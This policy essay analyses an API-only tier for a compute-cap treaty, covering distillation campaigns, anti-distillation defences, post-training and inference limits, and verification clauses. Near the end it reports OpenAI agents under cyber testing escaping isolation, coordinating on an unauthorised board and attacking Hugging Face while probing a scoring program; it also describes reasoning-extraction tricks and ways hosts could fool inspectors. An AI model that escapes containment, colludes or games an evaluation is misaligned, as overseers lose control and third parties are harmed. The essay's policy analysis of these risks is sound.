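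The advisory is weaker than the agencies' standing suggests. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. Later updates to V3 might explain some of the discrepancy, but the dates still don't fit. The agencies also list gpt-oss-20b, which anyone may download, among Moonshot's sources.

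They also say that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which came out in July. Fable 5 was on sale for three days in June before the government had it shut down until 1 July, so Moonshot would have had to work very fast. Anthropic mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or Mythos, and the press accounts link Fable to Zhipu.

The accused companies have said little in public. IBTimes UK reports that Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

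It seems very likely that large campaigns took place, since two rival companies and three agencies describe much the same methods. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic has quantified how much the campaigns improved Chinese models.

In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Chinese developers have too few chips to match American training runs, and that distillation gets more ability out of each chip than training from scratch. He wrote that distillation would not let them equal or overtake the United States, but that "it can bring the Chinese frontier to within a few months" of the American one. The Hindustan Times reports that he called for a ban on industrial-scale distillation. By contrast, in their open letter that month, Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and others treated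 distillation as a standard technique and wanted governments to act only against direct misappropriation. OpenAI later signed the letter.

Amodei's estimate fits the measured lag of about four months between downloadable and closed models, but distillation may not be what keeps the lag that short. Chinese laboratories also have strong researchers, read everyone's published work and build models that need less compute, and Zhipu says it trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Chinese chips. The next year should be a better test, because Anthropic says it has cut off most of the supply of model outputs for distillation. If distillation is as important as Amodei and the agencies believe, the lag should grow over that year, unless the distillers find another model to copy.

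### Why a compute cap can miss it

Suppose a student has 30 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 32 billion tokens of a hosted model's answers. The usual formula gives

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^10) ≈ 6 × 10^21 FLOP

This is below the 10^22 FLOP at which the MIRI draft would begin to monitor training, and about 6% of what it would allow for post-training an existing model. MIRI estimates that sixteen H100 chips need two years for 10^24 FLOP, so they would finish this run in about four days. A much larger student, with 50 billion active parameters, would also stay below the monitoring threshold, needing just under 10^22 FLOP for the same data.

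Collecting 32 billion tokens is well within what the distillers have already managed. At 1,000 tokens per answer, it would take 32 million exchanges, or about 11 days at Alibaba's peak rate.

Writing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a teacher with 200 billion active parameters would use about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP to write these answers, twice what the student's training takes. But the host does this computing as inference on an approved service, which the treaty permits.

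*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes this gap in the EU's AI Act and in a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Both used thresholds to decide which developers must test and report on their models. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that reusing an existing model can cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of up to about ten. Besides distillation, they consider two techniques from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error. In kickstarting, a trained program shows a new one how to do a task. In one experiment, the new program matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps and then surpassed it. In reincarnation, developers use earlier programs to speed up the training of a new one. This cut the compute needed to match the old program by a factor of 10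 to 15, and the compute needed to beat it by a factor of two to five.

For language models, the savings from distillation vary widely. In one study, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. MiniMA used 50 times less compute than its teacher, LLaMA2-7B, but LLaMA2-7B is downloadable, so the researchers could use its internal probabilities, which API customers generally can't see. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments they drew on were not designed to measure compute savings. A drafter can reasonably assume a tenfold saving, but someone with access only to a hosted model's text may save less.

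### Making the answers harder to collect

Distillation uses too few chips to be noticed, so the best place to stop it is the service itself. Hosts have several ways to do this, but each also burdens honest customers.

**Account checks.** Anthropic tightened verification in the programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, which the distillers had exploited most. Resellers adapted, and Anthropic estimates, according to CNN Chile, that their networks control hundreds of thousands of accounts, with false identities and stolen payment methods. Stricter checks would make false accounts more expensive, but they would also shut out people who lack the required documents, many of them in poorer countries.

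A rate limit of 100 requests a day would have forced Alibaba to use about 30,000 accounts instead of 3,500, and the larger networks could supply that many. Moonshot's accounts, at fewer than six forwarded requests a day, would have stayed well below the limit. But it would block a programmer whose coding agent makes several hundred requests in an afternoon. Limits on newly opened accounts make more sense than limits on everyone.

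A host can withhold the transcripts of a model's reasoning, or show only a summary. This makes it harder for customers to see how the model reached an answer, and distillers try to trick the model into repeating the hidden reasoning. One laboratory tested 12,000 requests on Claude, each with a different trick. Anthropic responded with a two-stage classifier that blocks such attempts, and it stopped new accounts from editing Claude's earlier context. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%.

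The 32 billion tokens in the earlier example would take 11 days to collect at Alibaba's peak rate, three and a half months after a 90% cut, and nearly three years after a 99% cut. That last delay would make many hosted models obsolete before anyone had finished copying them, whereas a 90% cut would only be a nuisance to a well-funded laboratory. Distillers can still train on final answers, and Anthropic admits that it hasn't yet faced a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past the new defences.

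Anthropic says it wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of requests. On a service with 100 million legitimate requests a day, that could still mean tens of thousands of wrongly blocked requests daily. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests in areas where its error rate is that low, so some honest customers will pay for requests that were wrongly blocked. Some developers had to rewrite software that used Claude, and Anthropic says it turned away significant revenue.

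**Detecting patterns.** Tens of thousands of near-identical requests for a data analysis from hundreds of accounts probably aren't innocent, even though a single request is. Anthropic looks for heavy traffic on a narrow skill, repetitive wording, and accounts that share payment methods or timing. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours. Pattern detection works well against campaigns like Alibaba's. It doesn't work on forwarded customer requests because they are too varied, although the host might still notice that many accounts lead to the same network.

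**Altered answers.** The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies subtly change their responses to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful. An honest customer suspected by mistake would then get a worse answer without knowing it. Anthropic tried something similar with Fable 5, which at first limited its help, without notice, on requests that looked like work on building frontier models. Researchers objected, and two days after the launch Anthropic said it would make the restriction visible. WinBuzzer (2026) calls the hidden safeguard a defence against distillation. But according to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, requests flagged as distillation already went to an older model with notice, and Anthropic's own message also concerned model development. A treaty should rule out secret alterations, also because an inspector testing the service could no longer trust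 the results.

A single careful host can't prevent copying. People who spoke to The Information, a technology news site, said that after Anthropic tightened its defences, DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose defences were looser. IBTimes UK stresses that no public technical evidence supports this, but one would expect it. If several models in the tier have similar abilities, how easily those abilities can be copied depends on the model with the weakest defences. A minimum standard for every host, with a duty to share information about suspect accounts, would therefore prevent more copying than further efforts by the most careful host.

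### Counting the teacher's compute

The treaty could also set a lower compute threshold for reused models. Pistillo and Villalobos propose lowering it in proportion to the compute the technique saves. If distillation cut the compute needed tenfold, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would become 10^23 FLOP for a student model.

The lower threshold works only if the treaty counts all the training the student has ever had. Suppose a developer trains a new 30-billion-parameter student on five trillion tokens of ordinary text before distillation. That training takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just under MIRI's cap, and distillation adds less than 1%. The lower threshold would put this model well over the limit. But the distiller could start with a model from before the treaty, for which the MIRI draft counts only new training. The 6 × 10^21 FLOP of distillation would then be legal even if the drafter also cut the post-training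 limit tenfold.

Pistillo and Villalobos have a separate rule that would count fine-tuning only when it used more than 15% of the original training compute. This rule would also miss distillation, because they derive the 15% from how models improve with more of the usual data, and a stronger model's reasoning is much richer than ordinary text.

Pistillo and Villalobos's other proposal is to cover every student whose teacher was above the threshold, however little compute the student used. Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total would have the same effect. Either rule would close the gap in theory, but they proposed it for reporting duties, and under a compute cap it would forbid the student altogether. The web contains so much text written by hosted models that almost any new model has learned something from an over-cap teacher. The rule would therefore need a minimum,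 perhaps a billion tokens of answers that the developer collected on purpose. Every campaign in the table except DeepSeek's first would probably exceed that.

It would be difficult to prove that a model was trained on another model's outputs. The student model's weights don't show which models it learned from, and two models can give similar answers for innocent reasons. An inspector would need the training data or records from the host, and a developer outside the treaty would supply neither.

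The rule would be much easier to enforce against hosts. Anthropic notes that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. The host of an over-cap model can train a better student model than any outsider because it has access to the original's internal probabilities, faces no rate limits and doesn't need to conceal what it is doing. If the treaty restricts only the original weights, the host could lawfully publish the student's weights. The tier should therefore bar a host from publishing the weights of any student that it trains on an over-cap model's answers above the floor, unless a regulator has tested the student and cleared it for release.

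## Keeping hosted models from being scaled further

An API-only tier would let companies keep selling their over-cap models, and critics can fairly object that this preserves the commercial incentive to scale them further. The weights would stay on the provider's computers, but the provider could still train them further or use more computation for each answer. It could also invest its earnings in chips and research, or use the model to help build a better one. A compute cap alone would not fully prevent any of this.

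### More training under the same name

Customers of a hosted service send requests to a named model, and the provider chooses which weights to run under that name. The provider can train the model further and replace the old weights without changing the name. Customers may notice different answers, but they can't compare the old and new weights because they don't have access to them.

Names are also a poor guide to weights in other ways. Anthropic sold one model as both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When Cursor, which makes programming tools, launched Composer 2 in March 2026, nothing in the name showed that the company had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Roughly a quarter of the pretraining came from that base, according to an employee cited in The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says the rest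 of the training consisted of further pretraining to add programming knowledge, then large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi checkpoint, and Cursor attributes 85% of its compute to additional training. That would be 5.7 times the compute used for the base model (0.85 ÷ 0.15). Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters. Assuming Moonshot trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the usual formula gives about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP for the base model and 1.6 × 10^25 for the additional training. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that Composer 2.5 matched Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on two programming benchmarks, one of them Cursor's own. A treaty that stopped new models but ignored further training of old ones would have allowed that improvement.

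The rule should identify an over-cap model by its weights. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one weight changes. An inspector who held the hash from the cut-off date could tell that a provider had altered the model. But the inspector couldn't tell from the hash how much training went into the change, and the hash also changes when an engineer merely stores the weights in a shorter number format to save memory. So the provider would have to keep a running total of the compute it had used to train the model and every model derived from it, whatever their names.

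### How much post-training 10^23 FLOP allows

The MIRI draft would allow up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training on a model that predates the treaty. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, that is

10^23 ÷ (5 × 10^26) = 0.0002, or 0.02% of its original compute

The same allowance is about 3% of DeepSeek-V3's compute, so a fixed limit is strictest, in relative terms, for the largest models.

Pistillo and Villalobos would not count fine-tuning that uses less than 15% of a model's original compute. For the same model, that threshold is 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 750 times the MIRI limit. They chose it because about 14.4% more training on ordinary data lowers a model's prediction error by 2%, roughly the smallest improvement that a test can distinguish from noise. By that standard, the effect of fine-tuning at the MIRI limit, 0.02% of the original compute, would be negligible. However, they acknowledge in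 a footnote that one fine-tuning method drastically improved performance on particular tasks with only 0.1 to 1% of the original compute. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, even 0.1% would be five times the MIRI limit.

Reinforcement learning is the kind of post-training that matters most here, and it uses more compute per token than ordinary training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts two operations per active parameter for each token the model writes in its attempts, then six more to learn from that token:

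reinforcement learning compute ≈ 8 × active parameters × generated tokens

The factor of eight becomes ten if the developer also runs a reference copy of the model on every attempt, as some methods do to keep the new version from drifting too far from it. DeepSeek-R1 has 37 billion active parameters, and Epoch AI reports an estimate that it generated about two trillion tokens during this stage. With a factor of eight, the formula gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, in line with the 6 × 10^23 that Epoch AI cites.

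The table compares that run and several others with the limit.

| Further training | Estimated FLOP | Multiple of the MIRI limit |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft), reinforcement learning | 4 × 10^19 | 0.0004 |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia), reinforcement learning | 1 to 1.5 × 10^23 | 1 to 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning | 6 × 10^23 | 6 |
| OpenAI's o3, if its predecessor o1 used as much as R1 | 6 × 10^24 | 60 |
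| Composer 2.5, all additional training | 1.6 × 10^25 | 160 |
| A stage costing hundreds of millions of dollars | 10^26 or more | 1,000 or more |

The o3 row is a guess, because OpenAI published a chart showing a tenfold increase from o1 to o3 but has not disclosed o1's compute. Epoch AI suggests R1 as a baseline in place of o1 only because the two models had similar scores. The last row is based on Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wrote in January 2025 that companies were working quickly to scale this stage up to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. All the reinforcement learning estimates in the table date from 2025 or earlier. Current runs at the leading laboratories are very probably larger, so they would far exceed what the MIRI limit allows.

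In reinforcement learning, a flagship model with 200 billion active parameters could generate only about 62 billion tokens of attempts, roughly 3% of what R1 generated, before reaching 10^23 FLOP. That would be enough to adjust the model's behaviour or teach it a narrow skill, but hardly enough to repeat the gains R1 made from reinforcement learning.

Smaller models could still improve a good deal under the limit. Epoch AI finds it remarkable how much developers have gained from small reinforcement learning budgets. R1's reinforcement learning stage cost only about $1 million, and at the same price per operation, the full MIRI allowance would cost about $170,000. Phi-4-reasoning did well on benchmarks with a tiny fraction of that allowance, but Microsoft had first trained it on the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3-mini, so its cheap final stage relied on expensive work by OpenAI.

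The wording leaves a larger gap, because Article IV of the draft prohibits "any post-training run" above the limit, and a developer could read this as permission for one run of 9 × 10^22 FLOP after another. Ten such runs would total 9 × 10^23 FLOP. A drafter should make the limit cumulative, as Pistillo and Villalobos do with their 15%, which they apply to fine-tuning "in one instance or in the aggregate".

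A drafter should also deal with model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a finished model and trains the enlarged version. This takes less compute than training a new model of the same size because part of the model is already trained. Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at 20 to 76%. The developer might then argue that the enlarged model is new and falls under the main cap of 10^24 FLOP, which is ten times the post-training allowance. The treaty should treat any model that starts from over-cap weights as the old model.

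A total ban on changes would be simpler to check, but it would stop providers from repairing a model's safety training. Fine-tuning the 200-billion-parameter flagship on 10 billion tokens of better refusals takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is well within the limit but slightly above the level at which the MIRI draft requires advance approval. Scher and colleagues propose that American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve each such run in writing, after the developer hands over its code and gives access to its data. A provider fixing a dangerous jailbreak would need a faster procedure, or would have to rely on its outside classifiers until the approval came.

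### More computation for each answer

The provider can also get better answers from the same weights by using more computation on each request. It can have the model write out more reasoning, or attempt a problem a thousand times and return the best attempt. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation on a request can have about the same effect as 100 times more training compute. The gains then level off in most subjects but continue in mathematics and programming, where 100,000 to a million times the usual computation can substitute for 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

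By this estimate, a hosted model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP could match one trained with 5 × 10^28 FLOP on suitable tasks. The experiments behind the estimate used much smaller models, so the figure is not reliable. But the method requires no training, so a limit on post-training would not prevent its use.

Cost limits further scaling of hosted models more than law does. If an answer costs one cent to compute, a thousand attempts at the same question cost $10. Few people would pay that for help with a letter, but an intelligence service would pay it to find an unknown flaw in a bank's software.

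Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that a model of modest ability can become a powerful agent when a developer gives it tools, a lasting memory and a program that keeps it working towards a goal. Ansari adds that training thresholds in the EU, the United States and Britain have ignored this. The MIRI draft also leaves such work alone, because its research controls are meant to cover the methods used to create frontier models, and its definition of those methods excludes anything that does not change a model's parameters, such as prompting. Scher and colleagues warn, however, that an innovation that made much better use of inference could threaten the agreement with little notice.

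Pistillo and Villalobos would convert unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the model's total. This could push a new model that was trained just under a cap over it, but it wouldn't further restrict a model that is already over the cap. A limit on computation per request, or per customer per day, would be more useful. The host already meters computation for billing, so it could apply a limit from the first day.

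Such a ceiling would limit customers but hardly limit the provider. Ansari assessed twenty ways of governing inference and found that the technology needed for fifteen is in commercial use. They work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability, and Ansari rated none of them adequate against a state running the model itself. The readiness ratings are one researcher's judgement, and a second person checked seven of the twenty. Even so, it is hard to see how anyone else could measure a provider's use when the provider controls the meters.

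### What the revenue can buy

OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion in late September 2026, according to unnamed sources cited in Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*. In mid-August, The Business Times had reported just over $40 billion in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*. Sales are unlikely to have grown by three-quarters in under seven weeks, so the two figures may measure different things. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a single source quoted in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026). A run rate projects recent sales over a full year, so it is a poor guide to what either company will have earned by December, and it doesn't measure profit.

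Under an enforced cap, a company can't lawfully spend this money on a larger training run, but final runs are a small part of what developers spend on computing. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only 9.6% went to the final runs of released models. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public, the figures were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to smaller experiments, generating training data and unreleased models.

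Those percentages have wide error margins and come from only three companies, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models. They also measure spending rather than compute, and experiments leave chips idle more often than a final run does. Still, a cap on the size of each run would leave a large part of that research lawful. Epoch AI puts the cost of DeepSeek-V3's 3 × 10^24 FLOP at roughly $6 million, and at that rate a run at the MIRI cap costs about $2 million. OpenAI's 2024 research budget would have paid for 2,500 such runs. A company that can afford that many runs at the cap is well placed to learn how to get more from each one.

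Developers can also spend revenue on chips, which can train models as well as serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and expects revenue and investment to let OpenAI and Anthropic increase their compute faster than the world total grows. Cursor is a smaller example. After building two versions of Composer on another developer's base model, it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute and a data centre that it says has the equivalent of a million H100 chips.

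The fear is a breakout, in which a company or government abandons the treaty and tries to build superintelligence before anyone can stop it. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and large training runs typically achieve 30 to 40% of that maximum. At 35%, a million H100s perform 3.5 × 10^20 operations a second. They could repeat a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run in about 17 days and complete one ten times larger in five and a half months. A company that had kept its data centres running for paying customers could start at once, without first having to rebuild closed ones.

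Scher and colleagues openly accept part of this risk. They write that a breakout might take a decade or more if governments scrapped the existing chips and the industry that makes them. They chose to keep the chips, under inspection and in fewer locations, partly so that people could keep using existing models. The API-only tier depends on the same tradeoff, since hosted models need chips to run.

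Money can also buy political influence. A company whose income depends on an ageing model has an obvious reason to lobby for a higher cap, or for an exemption for its next model. But the cap would also protect it from newcomers with larger models, so it might defend the treaty as long as it expected its rivals to comply. It is unclear which motive would prevail, and the answer could change if a competitor found a more efficient method.

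If hosting were banned, customers would move to permitted models and to over-cap models whose weights are already public, and other companies would earn money by hosting those. Demand for chips would therefore fall by much less than sales of the banned services. The companies with the most safety staff would lose the income that pays for those staff and for the classifiers and investigators described earlier. A treaty that allows hosting for these reasons should require hosts to keep paying for that work, since a company under financial pressure may cut it first.

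The ban would also make the agreement harder to reach, because it would turn investors, employees and millions of customers against the treaty before it had prevented anything. Governments can address the objection about revenue more directly by controlling what the money buys. They can inspect large clusters, limit new ones and restrict research into more efficient training. If they can't do those things, banning the hosted models would delay further scaling for an uncertain time, because investors who expect a breakthrough can fund the work without revenue from customers.

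### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

Efficiency research weakens a compute cap even if everyone obeys it. If efficiency triples each year, the rate the MIRI draft cites, a training run at the cap would match a run ten times larger using today's methods after about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3), and one a hundred times larger after 4.2. The amount of hardware that inspectors must find shrinks at the same rate. The MIRI draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100 chips from monitoring, but after 2.1 years fewer than two chips would do the work that sixteen do now. Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could monitor those.

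The threefold figure is an average over years of uneven progress. Ho and colleagues (2024), whom Scher and colleagues cite, estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at once. Epoch AI later described a similar jump with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which did far better than its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, on science and mathematics questions. Epoch AI credits a new training method rather than a lot more training compute.

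If efficiency improved sixtyfold a year, the top of Barnett's range, then in less than seven months a run at the cap would match what a run ten times larger achieves today. The cap would lose most of its effect before the first annual review. Efficiency gains also weaken the post-training limit, because a better method gets more from the same 10^23 FLOP, so that limit has to be lowered along with the main cap. Scher and colleagues would let the head of the treaty's technical body lower a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council, at first just the United States and China, approved it, so either government could end a reduction that hurt its own companies by withholding approval.

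The MIRI draft tries to slow efficiency gains by prohibiting research that would advance AI towards superintelligence. Developers could use only approved techniques in any run above 10^22 FLOP, and inspectors would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, but this is harder to believe because those people are not the only ones doing the research.

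### The developer's own use of the model

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic wrote that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, based on work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and no outsider has confirmed the figure.

If the 26% took no time and the rest went on as before, research would proceed 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The time until a run at the cap could match one ten times larger would fall from 2.1 years to just over a year and a half. This rough estimate overstates the effect of that share, since supervision takes time and many experiments have to wait for chips. But it leaves out any help Claude gives with the other 74%, and the share rose quickly in six months.

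This research bypasses the controls on a hosted service unless the company chooses to apply them. Its staff can run the model without the classifiers, spend as much computation on a problem as they like and use versions that customers never see. They can also distil a model that the company never releases, which Pistillo and Villalobos call an "incognito" model. Existing law offers little guidance. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act applies, with narrow exceptions, to systems that a company uses internally, but that nobody has properly worked out what the Act's duties mean for running a model.

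Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on cyberattack skills broke into Hugging Face, the company whose site hosts most downloadable models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

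The developer's own agents carried out this attack without a customer's request or any need for a copy of the weights, so account checks and limits on customers' requests would have made no difference. Publishing the weights would let anyone run similar agents with less supervision, so the breach is no argument for doing that. Ending public access would not have helped either if OpenAI had kept the model for its own tests. Rules about outside access do not restrict the developer's own use, and a closed model can do harm without its weights being released or stolen. If governments want the tier to cover that danger, they have to write separate duties for internal use, including containing agents under test and promptly reporting any escape.

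## Writing the rule and checking that it is kept

If the rule for the API-only tier said only that no developer may give outsiders the weights of an over-cap model, a company could comply and still publish a compressed version of the model, or install the model on a customer's machines and call the customer a host. A workable rule has to specify which models it covers, who may host them, what safeguards hosts must run, and whether anyone may fine-tune or update the weights. Each of these clauses can be read weakly enough that a company could comply without changing what it does.

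### Which models the rule covers

The coverage clause might read:

> This rule covers every model in the annex, and any other model, released or not, that a developer trained with more than [cap] FLOP before [date]. It also covers their checkpoints and descendants. A descendant is any model that someone makes by altering, compressing or further training those weights, or by training on more than a billion tokens of answers from covered models. Weights that a developer had lawfully published by [date] are exempt.

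The annex would name each known model and give a cryptographic hash of its weights. If the rule stated only the compute cap, a company could argue that its model had never exceeded it. Outsiders could not easily prove otherwise, because their estimates of a closed model's training compute are often wrong by a factor of two. The general wording after the annex would cover models that nobody has announced.

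A list also avoids a weakness in China's draft export controls, which cover, among others, models with at least two trillion parameters. ChinaTalk points out that a laboratory could choose a size just under that threshold. The developer of an existing model could get below it only by shrinking the model, and the smaller version would count as a descendant.

On the weakest reading of the rule, "model" means one exact file. A company could then get around the rule by quickly converting the weights to a lower-precision number format and publishing the new file, which would have a different hash. Compressed versions like this are also the ones people most want to download, because they run on cheaper machines.

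The Chinese draft has a gap of this kind. In answers to reporters, reprinted in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry exempted "lightweight" deployment on users' own devices but did not define "lightweight". If a treaty included the same exemption, a company could shrink an over-cap model until it ran on a good workstation and then sell copies.

The billion-token floor for distilled models has to apply to the total tokens taken from all over-cap models. Otherwise a developer could take 900 million tokens from each of five such models and stay under the floor for each one.

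The Chinese draft also controls source code, architecture designs and methods for faster training. An API-only tier can leave these out, because they can't be used to run the model without the weights, and controlling them would restrict a lot of ordinary research. The tier does have to cover checkpoints, because one saved on the last day of training is almost the finished model.

A company could also pass on its weights by selling itself. China now makes companies register any change that puts a listed technology under foreign control. ChinaTalk links this rule to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025, but a Chinese security review led to the deal's reversal. A treaty could transfer every duty to the buyer and require the buyer to be in a member country.

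### Who may host the weights

> Only hosts on the register may hold a covered model's weights. A host serves the model to other people from machines it controls, at sites that inspectors may enter without notice. It may not pass on the weights or any part of them.

The strictest option is to let only the developer host the model. But many developers rent computers from cloud companies, so most drafters will have to let approved clouds host it too. Without the words "other people" in the rule, a bank could get and keep the weights by registering as a host and serving only its own staff.

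Some customers, such as hospitals and armed forces, will ask for a copy of the model on their own premises because they can't send their data out. This might be safer in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that runs only code both parties have approved and hides its contents from the machine's owner. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected basic versions soon but warned that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. A drafter could therefore reasonably allow a sealed installation in a hospital but refuse one in a foreign defence ministry.

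Foreign data centres are a harder case. Other governments will want over-cap models on their own soil, especially since an American order shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that President Macron warned at that month's G7 summit of the damage if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next. But each extra site is another place from which someone can steal the weights.

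The Chinese draft treats installing a covered model abroad as an export, but the developer can get an automatic licence if it uses its own overseas cloud. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) stresses that the legal result depends on both the technology and how it goes abroad. Ownership of the cloud is a reasonable first test, but a treaty's rule should also depend on whether the host country admits inspectors. A developer's own data centre in a country outside the treaty would pass the Chinese test, but inspectors could not enter it.

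The clause also has to say whether remote use counts. In October 2023 the United States barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not say whether that included renting out the chips' computing time. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), data centres in Southeast Asia bought the chips, and Chinese companies appeared free to rent them until a new rule restricted the practice in November 2026. The government now maintains that the old wording already prohibited it.

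The new rule applies to data centres that supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An H100 chip rates about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 chips. That may suit a rule about large-scale computing, but 16 H100s have enough combined memory (1.28 terabytes) to hold a one-terabyte model. A hosting clause therefore has to count copies of the weights, because a limit on chips would miss a small host.

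### Safeguards, fine-tuning and updates

> A host must check who its customers are, including those who buy through resellers. It must screen requests and answers, keep records for at least 30 days, act on signs of misuse and pass unannounced tests of the live service.

Inspectors should test how well safeguards work, because if the treaty asked only for "appropriate safeguards", a host could comply by installing a classifier that almost never triggers. They could require safeguards that take a skilled team with current tools at least a set number of hours to defeat with a universal jailbreak, and raise that number as defences improve. A rule that safeguards may not get worse would be easier to agree on, but it would favour companies that started with poor ones.

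Without the reseller wording, a host could also comply by verifying one large reseller and never learn who the reseller's thousands of customers are. Applying the wording will take work. Ansari notes that identity checks on people who rent chips for training involve a few large, long jobs, whereas a hosted model receives huge numbers of small requests, many of them from programs. Monitoring requests also intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. Inspectors should see samples with the names removed unless they have reason to suspect a particular account.

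Fine-tuning through the service needs its own clause:

A host may fine-tune a covered model for a customer if it vets the data, tests the result and keeps all altered weights on its own machines.

A total ban would be easier to check, but it would take away a service that many businesses use. The last condition matters most because without it a customer could order a trivial adjustment and receive the whole altered model.

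The compute limit is hard to apply to customers' fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model with 200 billion active parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP. If every customer's job counted towards the 10^23 FLOP that the MIRI draft allows for post-training, about 830 jobs of this size would use up the allowance. If none counted, a host could disguise its own training as customers' jobs and merge the results. A fair compromise would give each customer a small separate allowance and forbid the host from merging the fine-tuned models or building on them.

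Before serving an updated version, the host should register its new hash, the purpose of the update and the compute used, which should count towards a cumulative limit. A term such as "maintenance" is the weak point, because a company could use the whole allowance to improve the model's programming skill and describe the work as a safety repair. Inspectors could compare test scores before and after the update, but Scher and Thiergart caution that the science of evaluating models is at an early stage, and a modest gain may not be distinguishable from random variation in the scores.

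### Checking the copies

An inspector would start from a register of every host, site and stored copy of each covered model, including backups. People could do much of this checking now. Scher and Thiergart propose visiting data centres to count the chips and install cameras, which would show whether declared chips stay where they are. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include on-site inspectors.

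If a stored file's hash matches the register, the file has not changed, but the host could still be using a different one to answer customers. Ansari lists lying about which model is running as one way a host could cheat.

One remedy is to rerun a random sample of recorded requests on the registered weights and compare the answers. Scher and Thiergart discuss rerunning work this way to check training records. The reruns would need a data centre that both governments trusted with the weights, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Even with the same weights, the answers would differ slightly because services add some randomness and chips round numbers differently. A trusted execution environment could confirm which weights were running without a rerun, but the doubts about its security would remain.

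A register doesn't help find undeclared copies. A thief could serve a stolen one-terabyte model on the sixteen H100s that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep outside monitored sites. Satellites would not help either. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest data centre they can reliably detect is about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100s.

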